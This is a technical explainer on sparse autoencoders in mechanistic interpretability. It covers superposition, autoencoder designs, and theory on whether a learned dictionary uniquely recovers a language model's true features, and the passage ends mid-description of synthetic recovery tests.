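# Sparse autoencoders as tests of learned representations: what a recovered dictionary shows about a model

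## Sparse autoencoders and the hypothesis they test

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, neural network. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands or even millions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that takes neural networks apart to try to explain what they compute, and it has been one of the field's most popular tools since 2023. Its appeal is partly practical, because people would like to read what a language model represents, and partly scientific, because a rewriting that works well looks like evidence about how the model stores information.

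### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each position also has a vector called the residual stream, which runs through the whole stack and to which every layer adds its output. Each layer also contains a sub-network, the MLP, whose activation has one entry per neuron.

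A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and directions in that space can have meaning. In a famous early example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen". Findings like this led to the view that a network represents features, variables such as "this text is in Arabic script", as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the feature's current value. Only this sum has to be linear, so a feature's value can be a very complicated function of the text.

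A feature is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions and leaned towards a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons in vision models seem to work that way, but such neurons appear to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic.

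One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space can contain only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with $d$. A network could therefore represent very many features, each with its own direction, with some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, few are active together and the interference stays small.

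Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to see whether training ever produces this arrangement. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers that play the part of features. Each number is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the model then tries to get the list back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

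ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss is $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. After training, column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$.

With five features and two dimensions, the model stores more features as they become sparser. When the features are dense, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

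In the pentagon, features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length 1, a feature active at value 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two far corners. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31 readings, though it also lowers the active feature's own reading. When two features are active at once, their combined interference can be more than the bias removes, so this arrangement only helps when features are rarely active together. Without the ReLU, the model stores only the $m$ most important features, however sparse the features are.

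Superposition occurs in at least some networks, and the researchers know the true features in this one because they put them there. But Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

Polysemantic neurons don't settle the matter either. Bricken and colleagues give a neat counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one of the four, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of them, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron although nothing is in superposition. (Other researchers have since questioned the starting observation, and argue that neurons are more readable than this picture assumes.)

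### From the hypothesis to an autoencoder

Applied to a real model, the hypothesis says that every activation $x$ at a given layer is approximately a sparse sum:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with only a few } a_j \text{ different from zero}$$

Here the $f_j$ are fixed feature directions, which outnumber the dimensions of $x$, and the $a_j$ are the values of the features on this input. Most versions add a constant vector. Researchers can record as many $x$ as they like, but they know neither the directions nor the values and must find both at once.

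A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row in $W_{enc}$ determines when it fires, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns make up the dictionary. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions. In the original design, $\sigma$ is ReLU. The general form has hardly changed since. For example, *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for latents connected with virulence in proteins, uses the same two equations.

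Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of the latents and pushes most of them to zero. Ideally the penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents, but the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training uses L1 instead. Designers also fix the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

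For example, suppose a model stores three features in a two-dimensional layer, 120 degrees apart: $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $f_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose also that the autoencoder has learned exactly these directions and uses them for both encoder and decoder, with every encoder bias at −0.1, no decoder bias, and $\lambda = 0.2$.

Let the first feature be active at value 2, so that $x = (2, 0)$. The three encoder rows give 2, −1 and −1. The bias turns these into 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and ReLU leaves $z = (1.9, 0, 0)$. The decoder outputs $1.9 f_1 = (1.9, 0)$. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a loss of 0.39. An exact reading of 2 would have no error but a penalty of 0.40, so the slightly low reading has the lower loss. This known defect of the L1 penalty is called shrinkage.

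Now let the second feature also be active, at value 1, so that $x = 2f_1 + f_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$. The encoder rows give 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the latents are $z = (1.4, 0, 0)$. The second latent is zero because the first feature contributes −1 to the second feature's reading, which cancels the second feature's own contribution of 1. The squared error rises to 0.76. The encoder misses an active feature even though the dictionary is perfect, because having two of the three features active at once is too dense for a two-dimensional space.

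Most later designs change only how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 directly and removes the L1 term, along with the shrinkage it causes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took the design from earlier work on images and, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled it up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the TopK rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $n$ activations, so a complicated input can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch.

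JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$. A latent below its threshold outputs zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these autoencoders with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient where the function jumps.

Matryoshka autoencoders order the latents as well as limiting how many are active. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Early latents therefore tend to learn broad features, and later ones add refinements.

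### Where the idea came from

Sparse autoencoders grew out of a theory about vision. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary to reconstruct patches of natural photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. The training did not specify edges, but the learned elements were small oriented edges that closely resembled the patterns that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model.

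After *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, the same reasoning could be applied to a model's activations. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, then a dictionary trained only for reconstruction and sparsity should find those directions without labels. A linear probe, by contrast, is a classifier trained on labelled examples to read one concept from the activations, so somebody has to think of the concept first.

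In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover known directions in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from twice as many directions as there were dimensions, then trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on them. To their "slight surprise", the decoder directions closely matched the true ones, measured by each true direction's similarity to the nearest decoder direction. They had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations well but recover the directions badly, and this did happen when the penalty was too weak. On a small language model's activations, the results differed enough from those on artificial data that they would not say whether they had found the model's features.

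More powerful algorithms exist for this problem than a single layer with a ReLU, but Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly on purpose. They tried several classic methods and preferred the autoencoder for two reasons. First, it can handle billions of activations. Second, and more relevant to what a dictionary can prove, a stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot read. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly pick out whatever the encoder can.

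### What the two papers of 2023 measured

Two papers then applied the method to language models within weeks of each other. Both call the autoencoder's units "features", but "latents" is safer because "features" somewhat presupposes that the units match the model's learned representations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mostly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score interpretability automatically, they used GPT-4 to describe each latent from text on which it fires, then GPT-3.5 to predict the latent's activity on other text from that description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description of the highest-scoring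 latent mentioned the number 5 first.

On average, the latents clearly scored higher than the model's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). This advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the autoencoder had almost no advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring may be partly to blame, since latents in late layers may be easier to understand from their effect on the output, which the scoring didn't measure. That is plausible, but it leaves no good evidence either way about the late layers.

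They also intervened on the model by taking sentences where Alice gives something to Bob and swapping in latent values recorded from a sentence about Vanessa. They counted how many latents they had to change before the model's predictions matched those for the Vanessa sentence. This took fewer changes than with PCA directions, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not show the same advantage. The reconstructions were lossy. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40.

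Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied an even smaller model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, in far more detail. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. One team member graded 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using a rubric where anything above about 8 felt quite interpretable. The grader saw weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons look interpretable if one checks only their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that the grader couldn't even form a hypothesis.

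In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of latents and neurons to guess which next tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The gap between latents and neurons is much narrower here than in the human grades.

The case studies are probably the most persuasive part of the paper. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does anything similar. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model predicted Arabic text less well. They also found a latent in a second transformer, trained from a different random start, and its activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first latent. Bricken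 and colleagues say they picked such examples because these are easy to analyse.

When they replaced all of the layer's MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. With the largest dictionary and a weaker penalty, it kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also made finer distinctions. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while the one with 4,096 had three and the one with 16,384 had many more.

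### From a good dictionary to the model's features

These results are decent evidence that sparse dictionaries of readable directions exist for small language models. People often make the further claim that these directions are the model's features, the variables it really represents and computes with. Researchers were more cautious about this claim in the 2023 papers than in much of the later work. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They remain agnostic, but lean towards the first view because of the matches between separately trained models. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They read this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition.

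A dictionary can also score well on reconstruction and sparsity without revealing any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited latents that uses only one at a time. It could have a latent for every direction in the space and reconstruct every activation perfectly, with L0 at its minimum.

Activations reflect the statistics of the text as well as what the model has learned to do with it, and training a dictionary on them doesn't separate the two. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their transformer with its weights shuffled. They found many latents for single tokens but little else they could interpret, which they took as a sign that training had given the original model's activations richer structure. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports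 that the usual quality metrics are broadly similar for random and trained transformers. Since a random transformer has no learned features, good scores on these metrics don't show that a dictionary has recovered any.

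## Stating the claim and asking whether the decomposition is unique

Someone who says that a sparse autoencoder has found a model's features may be making any of five claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. Compression: each activation is close to a sum of a few directions from the dictionary.
2. Uniqueness: one dictionary does this better than any other, apart from the order and length of its directions.
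3. Representation: the dictionary's directions match variables that the model represents.
4. Use: the model computes with those variables.
5. Completeness: the dictionary has a direction for every such variable.

Compression is the easiest claim to check. This requires measuring explained variance and L0 on activations held out from training, then comparing them with the same measures for a simpler method, such as PCA. The comparison matters because good scores can be easy to get. For example, the hypothetical dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe, with one latent for every possible direction, would score perfectly.

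A dictionary can compress activations well without being the only one that does. Suppose the activations spread evenly over a plane. Four latents, one for each direction along any two perpendicular lines in the plane, can reconstruct every activation exactly with at most two active at a time. Rotating both lines by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary with the same score. Evidence for uniqueness has to come from theoretical conditions that rule out such ties, or from repeating the training and comparing the results. Agreement between runs suggests uniqueness, but runs can also agree because they share an architecture and its biases.

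Even a unique dictionary might describe the text rather than the model, a concern raised by the results on random transformers. To support the claim that a model has learned to represent a particular variable, a researcher needs to show that a latent tracks that variable, including by staying inactive when it should, and that similar latents don't appear in an untrained model.

A model may represent a variable that no later layer uses. To show that the variable is used, researchers have to intervene by changing the latent's value and checking whether the output changes in the way expected from the variable's meaning. Bricken and colleagues found such a change when they removed their Arabic latent.

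We can't currently show that a dictionary is complete. Showing that the model uses one direction, or a thousand, doesn't show that there are no others. Completeness would require that the reconstruction error contain nothing useful to the model and that larger dictionaries stop revealing new distinctions. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries met neither condition.

The order of these steps matters less for claims about single latents. There is decent evidence that the small transformer uses the Arabic direction, and that evidence doesn't depend on whether the other 4,095 directions in the dictionary are unique. So it helps to say whether a claim is about one latent or the whole dictionary.

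Uniqueness has the most developed theory of the five, much of it from signal processing and older than language models.

### When one sparse code beats all the others

Start with the easy case, where the true dictionary $D$ is already available and only the codes are missing. Its columns $f_1, \dots, f_N$ all have length 1. Because there are more columns than dimensions, an activation $x = Dz$ always has many possible codes, and whether a sparse one stands out depends on how much the columns overlap. The usual measure is the mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two of them:

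$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \lvert f_i^{T} f_j \rvert$$

It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that a code with fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active entries is the unique sparsest code for its activation.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, and let $w = z - z'$, so that $Dw = 0$. Let $m$ be the number of nonzero entries in $w$, and let $w_i$ be the largest of them in absolute value. Multiplying $Dw = 0$ by $f_i^{T}$ gives

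$$w_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} w_j \, f_i^{T} f_j$$

The sum has at most $m - 1$ nonzero terms, none larger than $\mu \lvert w_i \rvert$. So $1 \le (m-1)\mu$, which means $m \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. Two codes for the same activation must therefore have at least $1 + 1/\mu$ active entries between them, so if one has fewer than $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, the other must have more.

The three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier example have $\mu = 0.5$. The bound is then 1.5, so it guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active entry. A code with two active entries may not be unique. The activation $(1.5, 0.87)$ came from $2f_1 + f_2$, but it also equals $f_1 - f_3$ and $-f_2 - 2f_3$, because the three directions sum to zero. Latents in a ReLU autoencoder can't be negative, however, which leaves $2f_1 + f_2$ as the only two-entry code. A code can therefore be unique even where the bound doesn't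 guarantee it, if another constraint rules out the alternatives.

### When the dictionary itself is unique

With a real model, the dictionary $D$ and the codes are both unknown. Even in the best case, the order and lengths of the directions remain arbitrary. We can reorder the directions without changing the reconstruction if we reorder the codes to match, and we can double a direction's length if we halve its values.

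In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein gave conditions under which the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scaling of its directions. The codes have to be sparse enough to be unique under the true dictionary. For every combination of $k$ directions, there must also be more than $k$ activations that use exactly that combination, and these must not have coincidental linear dependencies.

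The variety is needed because each direction is found where two planes meet. All activations that use the same two directions lie in one plane, and three of them are enough to identify it, since three unrelated points would almost never share a plane through the origin. Activations that combine $f_1$ with $f_3$ lie in a second plane, which meets the plane of $f_1$ and $f_2$ along the line through $f_1$. If $f_1$ never appeared without $f_2$, there would be no second plane and no way to tell where in the first plane $f_1$ lies.

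*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) derives the number of samples that guarantees uniqueness under several assumptions about how the data arise. If its conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data with sufficiently sparse codes has found the original dictionary. This is roughly the inference that users of sparse autoencoders want to make. But it requires exact reconstruction, which no autoencoder achieves on a language model, and a great deal of data. With 3,200 directions there are about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ combinations of five, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. The sample counts in these proofs are sufficient, and much less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem would not then justify the conclusion.

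A unique dictionary may also be very hard to find. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that for $n$ directions in $n$ dimensions with random sparse codes, on the order of $n \log n$ samples determine the codes uniquely. They also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm recovers both the codes and the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough. But a square dictionary has no superposition, so this result doesn't cover the case that matters for language models.

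Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. Their polynomial-time algorithm learns any dictionary in which no two directions overlap by more than a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of dimensions. It tolerates a good deal of noise and allows nearly as many active entries as the best methods could handle when the dictionary was already known. The guarantee doesn't extend to an autoencoder trained by gradient descent, even on the same data, because it was proved only for this algorithm.

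### An example with 3,200 directions

Take 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the size of a synthetic experiment in the next section. They can't all be nearly perpendicular. A standard result called the Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions could possibly have:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{3100}{100 \times 3199}} \approx 0.098$$

At that value, the guarantee covers codes with fewer than $(1 + 10.2)/2 \approx 5.6$ active entries, so at most 5. This is the upper limit for the best conceivable arrangement, which may not exist.

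Random directions do much worse. The overlap between two of them is typically around 0.08, but with 5.1 million pairs, the largest overlap is close to 0.5. The guarantee then covers only one active entry. A single pair with high overlap is enough to limit the guarantee this much, even though most activations don't involve that pair.

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. For this dictionary, it guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active entry, but the true limit is at least 50. With probability 1, any 100 of the random directions are linearly independent, so two different codes for the same activation must have at least 101 active entries between them. If one has 50 or fewer, any other must have at least 51, so the first is the unique sparsest code.

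That limit of 50 assumes perfect reconstruction and unlimited search time. There are about $10^{110}$ ways to choose 50 directions out of 3,200, and if a small error is acceptable, very many wrong choices will probably do about as well as the right one. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more practical estimate. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) explains that recovering $K$ active entries out of $N$ takes on the order of $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions. By that estimate, 100 dimensions would be enough for 19 active features if the unstated constant were 1, or 8 if it were 2.

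The same arithmetic applies to real dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues trained one with 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The lowest possible coherence is about 0.035, so the guarantee could cover at most 14 active latents, but their autoencoder used 36 on average. No dictionary of that size could pass the test at that L0, so failing it doesn't count against this one, though the theorem doesn't support it either.

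### What a single encoder pass misses

The discussion so far is about which codes exist, but an autoencoder also has to produce them, under a restriction that the classical theory doesn't have. For a given dictionary, let $J(z; x)$ be the training loss, squared error plus the L1 penalty, when $z$ is the code for $x$.

Sparse coding searches for the $z$ with the lowest loss and starts a new search for every activation. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes its code $f(x)$ in one pass, using the same weights each time. Statisticians call this amortised inference, since one round of training replaces all the separate searches. The extra loss that results is the amortisation gap:

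$$\Delta(x) = J(f(x); x) - \min_z J(z; x)$$

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) averages this gap over a dataset. The average is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal code for every activation.

The example with three directions already has a gap of 0.48 between the encoder's loss and the lowest loss a non-negative code can reach. For $x = 2f_1 + f_2$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the encoder returned $(1.4, 0, 0)$, with a loss of 1.04. An optimiser would find the best non-negative code, $(1.8, 0.8, 0)$, which includes both features and has a loss of 0.56.

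O'Neill and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind is unavoidable if an encoder with one linear step and a ReLU has to handle every sparse code. They assume more features than dimensions ($N > M$), at least two features that may be active together, and a dictionary that allows recovery in principle.

When the encoder receives feature $i$ alone, entry $i$ must equal the feature's value before the ReLU, and all other entries must be zero or negative. If feature $j$ is also active, its contribution is added to entry $i$, because the step before the ReLU is linear. Entry $i$ must still be correct, so that contribution must be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair of features, so feeding in the $N$ features one at a time would produce an $N \times N$ diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal, which has rank $N$. But everything the encoder receives has passed through $M$ dimensions,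 so the rank can be at most $M < N$, which is a contradiction.

The theorem shows only that the encoder fails on some codes. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs of successful recovery, because those proofs concern typical random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary. The argument also doesn't apply to an encoder that refines its answer over several passes. How much the gap matters in ordinary use is an empirical question.

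The test used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. With the true dictionary supplied, replacing the encoder with a small multilayer network made the codes nearly 10% more accurate, measured by their correlation with the true values. Optimising each code separately did better still. When both the dictionary and the codes were unknown, sparse coding beat the autoencoder by more than 10% on the codes and about 10% on the dictionary. The dictionary result is probably more important, since it suggests that a weak encoder also makes the autoencoder learn worse directions. The multilayer encoder's advantage was slightly bigger in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the networks were trained on the true codes.

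The results on GPT-2 Small are less clear. O'Neill and colleagues compared a normal autoencoder, one with a multilayer encoder, and a version of sparse coding. They had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each, then use the descriptions to predict where the latents fire. The median score was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and around 0.6 for the other two. Sparse coding should also have scored well if better inference were all that mattered, but they hadn't tuned it for this scale, and it reconstructed the activations worst of the three.

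They conclude that interpretability doesn't require simple encoders. This seems fair, but it doesn't rule out Bricken and colleagues' worry that a powerful encoder might extract information the model itself can't, because a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation. Until somebody tests that directly, choosing an encoder means weighing errors in the codes against the risk of finding structure that only the encoder can extract.

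A latent's activation can be zero because the feature is absent or because the encoder missed it.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders themselves

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to prove when a sparse autoencoder, rather than dictionary-learning algorithms in general, recovers the true features. Most assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Even under that assumption, low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has recovered the true features.

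In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) consider features so rare that they practically never occur together. The reconstruction loss is then zero exactly when the autoencoder reconstructs each feature's direction. With more latents than features, it can do this in many ways, some of which recover no true feature.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without finding the true features. Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, never active together, and the autoencoder has three latents that read and write the directions $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The first and second latents together reconstruct $(1, 0)$ perfectly, and the first and third reconstruct $(0, 1)$. The error is zero, but each latent is 45 degrees away from the nearest feature. The problem shows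 up in the L0, which is 2 when it could be 1. If only one latent could be active at a time, the autoencoder could reach zero error only by having a decoder direction line up with each feature. Recovering the true features therefore depends largely on the sparsity constraint, and setting it too loosely allows wrong solutions like this one.

Training can also get stuck even when the right solution exists. In an example from Tang and colleagues with the same two features and two latents, one latent fires for both features and writes their average, while the other never fires. The loss is well above zero, but its gradient is zero for all the weights, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

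*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that an autoencoder with the same weights for its encoder and decoder fully recovers the true features as the probability that any given feature is absent approaches 1. If the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is also unique. In practice, the sparsity condition means that hardly any activation contains more than one feature.

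When more features are active, recovery can fail for reasons that no encoder could fix. In one example, two features point in opposite directions in the same dimension. Their true values are 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder outputs 0.2 and 0, because the activation contains only the difference between them. The output is sparser than the true code, so the example shows that the sparsest code need not be the true one. This failure is different from the amortisation gap.

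Language models clearly don't meet these conditions. Cui and colleagues assume that features occur independently, but in text an Arabic letter implies Arabic script. Autoencoders on language models also typically need dozens of active latents. The proof of recovery further assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap, which is geometrically impossible for the number of features people have in mind. A $d$-dimensional space has room for at most $2d$ such directions, so 100 dimensions can hold at most 200 features, not 3,200.

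Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow more than one active feature and any amount of superposition. Their uniqueness theorem has four main conditions:

- The number of features active at once stays bounded as the total number of features $n$ grows.
- A feature's average value, when it is present, isn't too small.
- Of the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$.
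- The overlap between any two feature directions shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

Under these conditions, any other dictionary that also satisfies them approximately matches the true one, except that its features may differ in order or length, or may split one true feature into several finer ones. The theorem therefore identifies the smallest set of features, but it doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will learn that set rather than a larger one.

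Of the conditions, language most obviously breaks the limit on co-occurrence. For 3,200 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 1.8%, and for a million it is 0.1%. Plenty of features in text must co-occur far more often than that. The limit also seems to matter in practice, at least for the training method Chen and colleagues propose. With 256 artificial features, the share the method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

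Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method finds every feature within a fixed number of training steps. They assume random feature directions, a smoothed ReLU, fixed biases and latents that barely influence each other during training. With three equally strong features per activation and latents that fire 1% of the time, the proof requires roughly a million latents per feature. In their simulations a few per feature were enough, and they think this is because interacting latents avoid learning the same thing twice, an effect the proof ignores. The theorem shows that gradient descent can recover the features, but it offers little guidance to someone using an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

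Nobody can check whether a dictionary recovers the true features of a real model, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask a more modest question. They ask whether two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from order and sign. Two runs that disagree can't both be right, though agreement doesn't rule out that both are wrong.

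A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with four directions in a single plane, where two different pairs of latents can each reproduce anything in the plane. Two autoencoders could share this dictionary exactly, have the same error, and still activate different latents. They prove only that such dictionaries exist, and their example is rather contrived, but it is a good reason to compare codes as well as directions.

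Their positive theorem replaces coherence with a condition that is less sensitive to one bad pair. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property at level $\delta$ if, for every sufficiently sparse code,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

In other words, any small group of directions is close to perpendicular. Checking every group is hopeless, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for groups that arise by pooling the active latents of two observed activations. They also assume that the latents occur in varied enough combinations and with varied enough values. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions and have a small error on practically all inputs must nearly agree, and the disagreement goes to zero as the error does. (When they later checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, they found that the assumption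 about varied values was too weak, and they repaired it.)

The theorem suggests changes to the autoencoder that greatly improve agreement between runs on artificial data. With 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder shared only 11% of their active latents. This rose to 99.7% with negative latents allowed, an encoder that makes several passes, and a term that encourages the isometry condition. The standard version was at a disadvantage, though, because the artificial features took negative values and TopK latents can't. It would have needed about twice as many latents to represent the same features.

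On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the gains were smaller and came from a different change. The overlap in active latents was 40% for TopK and 63% with negative latents allowed, but the full set of changes lowered it to 38%, despite giving the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be close enough to sparse sums for any of these theorems to apply. The paper's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

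The theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small, and TopK on Pythia clearly doesn't meet that condition, with a squared error of about 0.17 for activations scaled to length 1. The condition on combinations is also doubtful if the latents follow the true features. It rules out any latent that fires only when some other particular latent does, and a latent for an Arabic letter would fire only when the one for Arabic script does.

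Anyone with a trained autoencoder can at least estimate the isometry condition from the decoder and a sample of codes. Nelson and colleagues' extra training term lowered the estimate on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, where 0 would be perfect. But this measures the directions that the autoencoder learned, and the true directions could overlap far more. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a good value doesn't show that the autoencoder has recovered the true directions.

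## Testing recovery where the true features are known

To see whether an autoencoder recovers true directions, we need activations whose true directions we already know. The usual solution is to make them up:

1. Choose a number of dimensions $d$ and a number of features $N$, and draw a random direction $f_i$ of length 1 for each feature.
2. For each artificial activation, pick a few features at random, give each a positive value, and add up the directions multiplied by their values.
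3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these activations alone, without the directions or the values.
4. For each true feature, find the decoder direction $w_j$ closest to it and record the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i^{T} w_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

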